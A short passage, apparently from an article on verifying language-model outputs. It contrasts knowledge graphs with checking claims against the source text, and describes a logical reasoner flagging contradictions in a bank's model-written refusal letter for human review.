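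A knowledge graph could miss one of the false statements that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. A text about Korean historical records included the claim that the passage mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. A knowledge graph would probably confirm that these annals exist and are Korean historical records, but the passage did not mention them. The researchers found the mistake by comparing the claim with the passage.

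A reasoner could be more useful for finding contradictions within an explanation. If a language model wrote that the bank had refused a woman because she owned no home, but her form listed a mortgage, a reasoner with the rule that people with mortgages own homes would report a conflict. The bank could then review the case before sending the letter. It should not let the reasoner correct the letter automatically, because she might be the woman whose son owns the flat, in which case the language model was right.
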